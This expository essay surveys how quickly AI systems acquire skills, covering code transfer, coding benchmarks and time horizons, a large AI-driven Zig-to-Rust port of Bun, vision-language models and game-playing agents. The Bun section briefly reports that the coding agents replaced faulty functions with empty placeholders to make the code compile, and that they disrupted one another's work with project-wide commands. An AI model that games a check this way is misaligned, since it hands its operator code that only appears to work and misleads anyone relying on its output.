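The English text may already have contained some Python, which the models could have been remembering. To check, Hernandez and colleagues added Python equal to 0.3% of the text, about the amount of hidden Python needed to explain the larger models' performance. If hidden Python were the explanation, this should have doubled those models' effective data. Their effective data instead went up 4.5 times, so most of the original effect was probably real transfer.

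The researchers also tried a starting point closer to Python, training models on half text and half code in other programming languages. The fitted constants changed to k = 210,000 and α = 0.096, while β stayed at 0.38. For the 40-million-parameter model, the benefit is about 546 million characters, not quite four times that of text alone. The researchers had expected the added code to help more.

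### Why Codex learned faster but no better

Chen and colleagues expected Codex to benefit from GPT-3's knowledge of English, since it had to follow descriptions written in English. Training converged faster when it started from GPT-3, but the final model was no better than one trained from scratch. They suggested that the code dataset was so large that GPT-3's earlier training no longer affected the final result.

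The transfer formula supports this explanation. Hernandez and colleagues fitted it only to models that had at most 10% of the Python they would need to get within about 1% of their best possible performance, and Codex had far more Python than any model in their experiments. Applying the formula to Codex anyway, with 12 billion parameters and somewhat over 100 billion characters of Python, gives a transfer equivalent to about 13 billion more characters of Python. That is roughly a tenth of what Codex already had, and a tenth more data makes little difference to a model's final performance.

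Earlier training can even do harm when there is a great deal of Python data. The smallest models that Hernandez and colleagues fine-tuned never caught up with models trained from scratch on the same large Python dataset. They called this ossification, meaning that earlier training had left the models' settings in a state that further training could not fully change. They thought larger models might behave differently, and better-tuned training might also have fixed the problem.

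Meta later built Code Llama by fine-tuning its general language model Llama 2 on code. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Meta's developers found this worked better, for a given budget, than training the same design on code alone. This is compatible with the Codex result, because the model that learns faster is ahead when training stops at a fixed budget, even if the other would have caught up later.

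That comparison is fair only if the language model already exists. Fine-tuning Codex took about as much computation as training the GPT-3 model it started from, so a developer who wanted only a Python model and had to build both would have needed about twice as much computation as for fine-tuning alone.

Transfer also has limits when data is scarce. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) used a formula with a separate term for the distance between the old subject and the new one:

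L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

L is the loss on the new subject, p is the amount of pretraining and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. A, α and β are fitted constants, with different values from those in the earlier formula. E is the error no training can remove, and G is the transfer gap. With unlimited pretraining the first term disappears, leaving G × f^(−β) + E. If G is large, the model still needs many examples from the new subject, however much pretraining it has had.

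For premise 3, this means earlier learning should help most in fields where examples are rare or expensive, provided the new field is similar enough to the old one. Programming had so many examples that learning language first mainly saved training time. The experiments cover only this one pair of subjects, and Hernandez and colleagues measured prediction, which is easier than writing a working program.

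### Whether code helps with text

Skills would compound more if learning to program also made a model better at other things. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues tested this in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), with models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Adding code to the pretraining data improved scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, and on world knowledge by up to 4.2%, compared with pretraining on text alone. These gains are relative, so an 8.2% gain would raise a reasoning score of 50 to about 54. Performance on code rose twelvefold.

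*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) found a less uniform benefit. A larger share of code in the training data helped models with mathematics and with tasks that require a structured answer, such as turning a sentence into a logical formula. But it could hurt them on tasks that depend on grammar, word forms or knowledge of the world. Some of the harm may arise because models have less ordinary text to learn from when code replaces it.

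It is also unclear which features of code improve reasoning. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models from five families on matched instructions in ordinary language and code, and damaged the code in controlled ways. Disrupting its structure generally did more harm than disrupting its meaning, and pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, could work as well as real code. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from orderly, step-by-step text, even if it isn't a program.

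A model that can already program may do better at other tasks without learning anything new. In *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025), models that could write and run code while answering averaged 70.2% on a task involving typing errors, compared with 52.3% when they reasoned only in words. Programming is a useful tool in such cases, but the benefit does not compound, because it does not shorten the training for the next skill.

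On this evidence, learning to code modestly improves language skills in some areas and weakens them in others. This benefit is much smaller than the halving of training time in the earlier illustration of compounding.

### Why programming moved quickly

A program is text, so developers could train a language model on code with almost no change to its design. They did not need cameras, motors or a new way of representing the world. Programmers had also put an enormous number of examples online, often with comments in English explaining what the code was for.

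Programming also suits reinforcement learning, because a test can check a function in a fraction of a second, without developers paying a person to judge each attempt. Chen and colleagues were already using tests to select training problems in 2021. They had Codex attempt each problem 100 times and discarded those it never solved, which they considered either ambiguous or too hard.

Checkable answers help outside programming too. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the language model DeepSeek V3 solved 22.1% of problems. DeepSeek R1, a version with further reinforcement learning, solved 84.2%. Reinforcement learning had mixed effects on language puzzles in the same comparison.

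Few fields have all three advantages. Law, for instance, has plenty of text, but no program can check in a second whether a contract will hold up in court.

### From short functions to long tasks

HumanEval's short functions soon became too easy. In 2023, researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago introduced SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects. A system has to find the relevant code in a large project and change it so that the project's tests pass. At first, the best model solved about 2%. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human reviewers had checked.

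Those two figures exaggerate the rise somewhat, because the subset leaves out many unclear problems and later systems had better tools. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems from the checked subset that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or a sixth of the subset, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Because faulty tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them, differences between systems near 80% are hard to interpret.

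METR uses a different measure. It times skilled people on a range of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, has each AI system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve:

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gave these approximate values:

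| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster doubling time at about four months.

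The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the system works on it. METR found that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 12-hour tasks about half the time on average, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

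The figures at the top of the range are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to locate its limit. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The scale is uneven as well. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the early growth in horizons was easier to achieve than it looked, and later growth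 was harder.

A more basic problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR times have no background knowledge of the project. An employee who knows the code would often be faster. METR also found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests alone.

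Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's records of its own work show the size of this gap. On real internal tasks, the task length at which AI succeeded 80% of the time was much shorter than METR's trend implied, and it grew far more slowly than that trend between June and October 2026. This evidence is useful because the tasks are real, but employees choose which tasks to give AI and may choose harder ones as it improves, which would hold down its success rate.

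METR has tried to address the problem with longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relayed an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models remained weaker where success depends on judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. These results are what one would expect if automatic feedback is a large part of why AI improved so quickly at programming.

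### Half a million lines in 11 days

The port of Bun shows what many copies of a skilled system can do on a suitable job. In May 2026 Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The port began on May 3, and Sumner merged it on May 14, after every test had passed on all six platforms.

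Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. If he is right, the port took about a hundredth of that engineering time, plus around $165,000 of computation at list prices. Nobody did the job by hand to check his estimate, and he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

The copies wrote the code quickly but took much longer to make it work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, they finished a full draft in about two days, but none of it compiled. Removing circular dependencies then exposed about 16,000 errors. The copies divided these among themselves, and two copies reviewed each fix made by another.

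Sumner had to step in several times. Early on, the copies disrupted one another's work by using commands that affected the whole project. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, they began replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders. He dealt with both problems by changing the instructions. He also read much of the code himself.

The port suited AI unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, did not depend on either language. Sumner could also split the work into 1,448 files and thousands of separate errors. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so completing a port that would take people a year is weak evidence that an AI has a year-long time horizon.

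Although the program passed the tests, Sumner later reported 19 new faults, all since fixed. Most were in code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside its coding product Claude Code on June 17, 45 days after the port began. The programmer Willison (2026) found the version number of the still unreleased Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports that part of the account.

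The port is good evidence for premise 4, that every copy can have what one copy has learned. No company could have found 64 engineers with identical skills and put them all to work that morning.

### More code and somewhat more software

Coding agents spread quickly once they worked. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined 129,134 GitHub projects and estimated that 16% to 23% had adopted coding agents within months of the agents' appearance. If software companies needed only code, their output should have risen sharply.

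Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records from more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, before and after adoption. With autocomplete alone, developers made 40% more commits (saved changes to code). The increase rose to 140% with the addition of interactive agents and 180% with the further addition of autonomous agents. But releases, the finished versions that developers make available to users, rose by only about 30%.

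Demirer and colleagues attributed the difference to the human work between writing code and releasing it, such as deciding what to build and checking that it is safe to ship. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. An invented example gives a sense of how strong this limit is. Suppose output Y depends equally on AI work A and human work H, both starting at 1:

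Y = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays at 1, output rises by about 24%. Even if A becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. Raising A to 2.8 therefore gives almost all the possible gain, and any more would have to come from speeding up the human part or handing it to machines as well.

The estimate describes how companies worked with the tools of 2025 and early 2026, and it could change as agents take over reviewing and testing, as they partly did for Bun. Developers also weren't randomly assigned to use the tools, so some may have adopted one just as they started a busy project. That would exaggerate the effect on commits and perhaps on releases.

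Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. Total usage might not rise even if the new apps were better, because people have limited time for apps and a better app may take users from an older one.

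## Vision: adding sight to a language model

A photograph is a grid of colored dots rather than text like code, so a model built to read text tokens can't take it in. Vision is therefore a harder test of premise 1, the general learner, than programming is. It also tests premise 3, because a model may have learned something from text that helps it make sense of pictures.

### How long people take

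Different parts of human sight develop on very different schedules. Newborns can distinguish simple patterns, but according to *Development of radial frequency pattern perception in macaque monkeys*, they see fine detail very poorly. Acuity, the sharpness of vision, improves rapidly in the first year and nears the adult level at roughly five to seven years old, depending on the test.

Contour integration is the ability to join separate edges into one continuous line, as when a person follows a branch partly covered by leaves. *The development of contour processing* reports that the visual system changes considerably in the first months after birth and keeps developing into adolescence. *Training-induced recovery of low-level vision followed by mid-level perceptual improvements* describes a 20-year-old man whose sight had developed abnormally. His acuity and contour integration were like those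 of a child no older than five or six. The researchers considered both underdeveloped for an adult, so neither ability is normally complete when a child starts school.

The age at which object recognition matures depends on how difficult the task is. *Deficits in Face Recognition and Consequent Quality-of-Life Factors* puts peak performance at about nine years for object and form tasks and about 31.5 years for face recognition. In *Development of Visual Systems for Faces and Objects* (Meinhardt-Injac, Persike and Meinhardt, 2014), people aged eight and older compared pairs of watches and pairs of faces. Participants aged 14 to 16 matched watches as accurately as adults but were still worse with faces.

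| Ability | In infancy | Adult level |
|---|---|---|
| Acuity | Very poor at birth, then improves fast | About 5 to 7 years |
| Object recognition | Perception of form begins | About 9 years for some form tasks, 14 to 16 for matching watches |
| Contour integration | Changes rapidly in the first months | Adolescence |
| Face recognition | Newborns prefer to look at face-like patterns | After 16, with a peak at about 31 |

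*The life-span trajectory of visual perception of 3D objects* suggests that this order arises because the coarse abilities a child needs for seeing and acting mature before the finer ones. A two-year-old can already find a cup on a crowded table. The first few years are therefore a more relevant comparison for a machine that answers questions about photographs than the three decades it takes people to become as good as possible with faces.

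Even those years overstate how long the learning takes, because the light-sensitive cells at the center of the eye are still changing shape in early childhood. Practice cannot make an infant see detail that the eye cannot yet pick up.

### Connecting an image encoder to a language model

The usual way to add sight to an existing language model is to attach an image encoder through a connecting layer. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an early and simple example built from parts that other groups had already trained. Later systems have long since overtaken it, but many use the same basic design.

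The image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into lists of numbers. LLaVA's encoder was CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match about 400 million pictures with their captions. It divides a picture into a 16-by-16 grid of patches and produces, for each patch, a list of 1,024 numbers that represent what the patch shows and how it relates to the rest of the picture.

A language model also works with lists of numbers. Before it processes a token, it converts the token into a list of a fixed length, which in LLaVA's 13-billion-parameter language model is 5,120. The connecting layer converts each patch's list to that length:

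H = W × Z

Z is the encoder's output, H is the converted version, and W is a table of adjustable numbers. W has about 5.2 million entries (1,024 × 5,120), a tiny addition to a model of 13 billion parameters. The language model receives the 256 converted patches alongside the tokens of the user's question and predicts the answer one token at a time, as usual.

At first W produces nothing useful, so Liu and colleagues trained it in two stages. In the first, they used 595,000 captioned pictures and kept the encoder and the language model frozen, so only W changed. They adjusted W until the language model produced the right captions from the converted patches. This stage took less than four hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

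In the second stage, they kept the encoder frozen and trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about pictures. This took less than ten hours on the same hardware.

Few such examples existed, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write them. They used a text-only version and gave it human-written captions and the coordinates of boxes around the objects in each picture. GPT-4 then wrote conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions as if it could see the scene.

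To test LLaVA, the researchers had GPT-4 grade its answers alongside answers GPT-4 itself had written from text descriptions of the pictures. LLaVA received 85.1% of GPT-4's score, compared with 21.5% for a version that skipped the second stage. On a more varied set of pictures, LLaVA received 67.3%. These percentages are ratios of grades, not the share of questions LLaVA answered correctly.

LLaVA could make basic mistakes. When shown a refrigerator that contained strawberries and yogurt, it answered that there was strawberry-flavored yogurt. Liu and colleagues thought it sometimes treated a picture as a "bag of patches," recognizing the objects without working out how they were related.

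### What the 14 hours leave out

Adding sight to the language model took at most 14 hours on eight processors, or 112 processor-hours. That figure excludes the much longer training that both of the main parts had already had.

LLaVA's language model was Vicuna, a version of Meta's LLaMA that other researchers had fine-tuned on conversations. Meta reported that training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA took about 135,000 processor-hours on A100s. OpenAI reported that training its largest CLIP encoder of this type took 12 days on 256 older processors, or about 74,000 processor-hours. LLaVA's own training added about 0.05% to the combined total of roughly 209,000 processor-hours. The comparison is rough because the processors differ in speed, and it leaves out the computation used to train GPT-4 and the work of the people who wrote the captions and drew the boxes.

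CLIP could also match pictures with descriptions before anyone connected it to a language model. LLaVA could name Elon Musk in a photograph even though he appeared in neither of its two training sets. Liu and colleagues inferred that CLIP's own training data might have included pictures of him. So the 14 hours of training mostly taught two already trained networks to work together.

That is still useful to a laboratory that has the parts, because it can connect one encoder to many language models and pay for the encoder's training only once. This supports a limited version of premise 3, in which a second skill comes cheaply because someone has already trained a separate network for most of it. For a domain where no such network exists, the developers would have to build it, and the 14 hours would be little help in estimating how long that takes.

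### Training on text and images together

Developers of leading models have since moved toward training on text and images together at much larger scale. Google trained its first Gemini models, announced in 2023, on text, images, audio and video from the start. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI instead started with a language model it had already trained on text. Moonshot continued that model's pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, roughly as many as Meta used for all of Llama 3.1's training.

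Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts text, images and video. Moonshot, quoted by SemiAnalysis, calls it a "native multimodal" model. The term means that the model was designed to handle several kinds of input itself, without a separate system to describe pictures to it.

With this method, the model learns about language and images in the same run, so there is no short final step to time. It costs far more than spending a day attaching an encoder, and developers would have little reason to pay for it if the cheaper method worked as well. Outsiders can't easily measure how much better it works, because the newer models are also larger and have better text data.

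### What reading teaches a model about pictures

A language model that has never received an image may still have read that forks have prongs and that shadows fall away from the light. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested which kinds of text prepare a model for vision. It reports more than 100 controlled experiments, which used 500,000 processor-hours in total.

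In one set of experiments, researchers trained 16 language models of 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as code, law, literature or food. They then connected each model to the same image encoder and gave it the same visual training, so any difference in the results came from the text. On questions about counting, space and three-dimensional scenes, the best models had trained on code, mathematics or academic writing, or on text that often describes visible things, such as art and food.

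Next, Han and colleagues varied the proportions. Text that describes the visible world helped at first, but adding more than a small amount made little further difference. Text that involves reasoning kept helping until it made up about 75% of the total. The best mixture they found had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual text.

Training on text also seems to prepare a model more for reasoning about what is in a picture than for perceiving it. Reasoning text helped models reason about pictures in much the same way with three different image encoders. Perception, such as reading a label or noticing a small object, depended more on the encoder and on later visual training. A general crawl of the web was the only text source that did clearly well for perception.

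Learning from code helped with vision, an example of skills helping each other across domains. But the effect was small, with average accuracy on visual questions ranging only from 30.7% to 32.7% across all the mixtures in the search.

A larger trial also gave a modest gain. Han and colleagues trained two models of 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, which took 128 A100s about 32 days per model. The first used a data mixture chosen for language, with 20% code and 5% mathematics. The second used 35% code and 10% mathematics. It scored 38.6% on the visual tests, compared with 37.3% for the first, and was also slightly better at language.

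Some of the gain may have little to do with sight. Han and colleagues found that models can answer visual questions from their wording, without using the picture, so a model that reasons better in words may simply guess better. When they asked for explanations, training on only code-reasoning text instead of none raised the share that were logically sound from 4.5% to 9.5%, and the average length from about 8 words to 53. Even the better model's explanations were mostly unsound, and the researchers acknowledged that their added length might partly reflect a style learned from code.

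The experiments also measured accuracy after a fixed amount of visual training, so they do not show how much the text reduced the amount needed. The results apply only to models with an attached encoder, because researchers cannot easily separate what a model learned from text and from images when it trains on both together.

### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, and language models are pretrained on trillions of words, far more than any child encounters. Researchers have therefore asked how much a network could learn from what a child actually sees and hears. *SAYCam* made it possible to test this with recordings from three infants who wore a small camera on a headband, near the center of the forehead. A wide-angle lens brought the view closer to the child's own.

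In 2024 Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from one of these children, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. That was about 1% of the child's waking hours. The data were around 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly things adults had said to the child.

The method resembled CLIP's. One part of the network turned a frame into a list of numbers, and the other did the same for an utterance. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less alike when they didn't. If "ball" is often said when a ball is in view, the network gradually links the two, though nobody points out which thing in the frame the word refers to.

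Vong and colleagues then gave the network a word and four frames from the child's recordings, only one of which showed what the word named. Across 22 categories, it chose correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP scored about 67% on the same test. The network's score fell to about 35% on photographs of 64 kinds of object against plain backgrounds, which looked quite different from the child's home.

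So ordinary experience contains enough information to learn the names of some common objects, even for a network with no built-in knowledge of objects or words. This is the best evidence in this area that machines do not always need enormous amounts of data to begin learning a skill. But the network learned only a small part of what the child did. It could not talk, follow an instruction or tell a story about what had happened. It also had written transcripts, while the child had to find the words in a stream of sound. A toddler who knows the ball at home can usually recognize one in a picture book, but the network was weakest at this kind of generalization.

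One child's recordings might have been unusually easy to learn from. A follow-up, *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, used automatically transcribed recordings from all three children, and networks again learned to match words with objects.

Matching single words is also an early stage of language. *BabyVLM* (2025) introduced a harder test, based on the two-word stage of children's speech. For each of 967 pairs of phrases, a model must choose the phrase that fits a picture, so it has to get a combination of words right. *BabyVLM* also introduced a miniature LLaVA, with a language model of about 7 million parameters and an encoder of 23 million, trained only on data meant to resemble a young child's experience. It therefore lacks the large pretrained parts that made LLaVA's short training possible.

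### Visual puzzles for young children

Large models trained on huge numbers of images can identify rare birds and answer university-level questions about diagrams. But a model that knows the subject may not need to examine the image closely, so these successes can hide poor vision. In one earlier study, a model scored 42.9% on a well-known set of college-level picture questions without receiving the pictures.

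In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this advantage by making 388 questions that require little language or general knowledge. They drew on textbooks for children under 12 and on tests of visual development. The person or model has to follow a line through a tangle, find two identical shapes, count stacked blocks or work out how a folded sheet of paper will look.

Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and most of the others scored below 25%.

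Chen, Xie and colleagues gave a shorter, 20-question version to groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school. Most of the leading models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini consistently scored above the three-year-olds, and it was still about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. Each question is worth five points, so the gaps between children and models are approximate.

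Adults got everything right when counting stacked blocks, while the best model scored 20.5%. In one puzzle, Gemini had to follow lines from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three colored bins. It described the route of each line in words, but switched to the wrong line at a crossing and swapped two of the bins.

Chen, Xie and colleagues think the trouble comes from turning shapes into words. A person can follow a curve by eye, but a description like "goes left, then curves down" can fit several lines where they cross. They also tested models that answer by drawing on the picture, which avoids words. The best of these got 18.3% on a related set of 280 questions, and none solved any mazes. So the need to answer in words cannot be the whole problem, although models that generate images may have weaknesses of their own.

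Scores improved only slowly with model size. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, they rose from 14.6% at 4 billion parameters to 22.2% at 235 billion, though the 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the smallest.

The scores were very different half a year later. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card reported results for several new models that could write and run Python code while working on the puzzles.

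| Who or what took the test | Date | Score on the full test |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | January 2026 | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2026 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | January 2026 | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 14.2% |
| Claude Fable 5, with Python | July 2026 | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Python | July 2026 | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3, with Python | July 2026 | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with Python | July 2026 | 81.2% |

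It would now be wrong to claim that AI systems cannot do these puzzles. The best one is within four points of educated adults.

It is less certain how much the models' vision itself has improved. With Python, a model can enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or write a program that follows a line through a maze. The January tests apparently allowed none of this. Moonshot reported results with and without Python on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual questions. Python raised Claude Fable 5's score from 23% to 46% and Kimi K3's from 23% to 41%, counting a question as solved if any of five attempts was right. Code could therefore account for a good part of the rise on BabyVision. Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles once the test was public.

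For someone who only needs the answer, it makes no difference whether the model saw the line or wrote a program to trace it. A system that can program can make up for weak sight, just as a person might use a ruler to compare two lengths. But as with other uses of code as a tool, the benefit doesn't compound. Writing code may also help less when there is no time to write and run a program, as when a car has to avoid a cyclist.

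The newest models still make many mistakes on harder material. Chartography, a test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, uses specialist graphics such as contour maps and survival curves from medical trials. Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 71%. The questions also require professional knowledge, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the model misread the picture.

The July 2026 results came a little over three years after LLaVA's release in April 2023, which is about the age of the youngest children in the BabyVision study. The training run that connected LLaVA's parts took 14 hours, but reaching near-adult scores on children's puzzles required years of research at several laboratories, larger training runs and models that could write code to help them see.

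## Games and driving: learning with and without a simulator

Machines have learned much faster where developers had a simulator, a program that stands in for the real activity, that was accurate and took little computing power to run. A computer can work out the exact result of a chess move almost instantly, so a chess program can practice against itself millions of times a day. A car on a real road takes a minute or two to cover each mile, and its mistakes can kill people.

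### Chess, shogi and Go in 55 hours

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It started with random moves and had no human games to study.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and a prediction of the final result. The search program uses these to explore how the game might continue, running 800 simulations before each move. It usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so the network can learn from its choices. Training lowers this quantity:

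Loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × ln p(a) + c × ‖θ‖²

z is the actual result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted. π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gave that move. The last term keeps the network's settings, θ, from becoming too large. A game has only one result, so wins and losses alone would teach the network slowly, as Turing expected of any pupil taught by reward and punishment. The search provides a correction at every move.

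| Game | Training time | Games played | Time to overtake an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Under 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |

AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It also beat Elmo, a champion shogi program, winning 90 games, losing 8 and drawing 2.

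These times depended on a great deal of hardware. In each run, 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips played the games while 64 newer ones trained the network. The 5,000 chips played about 1,360 games a second during the chess run. A single chip would have needed about five years to play all the games in that run. Someone who played 20 games a day for 60 years would play about 438,000, roughly a hundredth of AlphaZero's total. As with language, AlphaZero needed far more practice than a person but completed it in much less time.

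AlphaZero supports only part of premise 1, the general learner. Silver and colleagues used almost the same settings for all three games, but they trained a separate network for each, starting from random weights. The chess network could not have accepted a Go position as input, because the researchers encoded positions and moves differently for each game. They also supplied the rules, which the search needed to work out the result of each move.

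The three results are therefore not evidence for or against premise 3, compounding, because AlphaZero repeated the same method three times without any transfer. Compounding would hardly have mattered at this speed anyway, since the three runs would take only 55 hours in sequence. Development took much longer. DeepMind published its first paper on AlphaGo, the Go program that AlphaZero descended from, in January 2016, almost two years before AlphaZero's results.

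StarCraft II is a war game in which both players act continuously and cannot see most of what the other is doing. Learning it took more practice and some human help. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the game's Grandmaster league in 2019, began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, or about 18.5 years of play at roughly ten minutes per game.

AlphaStar then practiced against versions of itself for 44 days. DeepMind did not report the total in years, but its other figures allow an estimate. It trained 12 agents at once, each processing about 50,000 steps a second. Each step went through training twice, so about 25,000 a second were new, and a step covered about 0.369 seconds of the game:

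12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 44 × 86,400 ≈ 421 billion seconds

That is about 13,300 years of StarCraft, or 1,100 years for each agent. A person who played eight hours a day for ten years would accumulate a little over three years of play.

### What people already know about a new game

People bring prior knowledge to any new game, though these comparisons treat them as beginners. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much players rely on that knowledge. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, collects a key and reaches a door. They told players the controls but not the goal.

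The researchers then redrew the game in several ways. The layout and the shortest route stayed the same, but each version hid or reversed some visual cue. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain blocks replace recognizable objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes |
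| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Platforms and ladders no longer look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hide which blocks are objects | 7.7 minutes |
| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With all the cues hidden, players moved almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with about three times in the original. So many quit that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Because of those who gave up, the 20-minute average probably understates how hard that version was.

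Much of what looks like fast learning is therefore people using what they already learned. The most useful knowledge was very general. Knowing that distinct objects are worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike, mattered more than knowing what a key is for.

Prior knowledge may not explain the whole difference between people and machines. On a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key inputs, or 6,500 when new textures made its objects hard to recognize. A reinforcement learning agent with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million for either version. Changing the textures therefore cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. The remaining advantage could come from knowledge the new textures didn't hide, such as the fact that things fall, or from a better way of learning. The experiment can't separate the two.

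Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues put a princess in plain view and hid rewards elsewhere. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the human players did.

### ARC-AGI-3

An AI model that has read most of the internet also brings a lot of knowledge to a new game. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, designed a test of how efficiently such a model learns games it has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 of these games. Each has several levels on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, and the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal.

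The games are turn-based, so the player can think as long as necessary. They use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration. It kept the other 110 private and gave them different, harder mechanics to make it difficult for developers to train for the test.

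The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the system took:

Level score = (h / a)²

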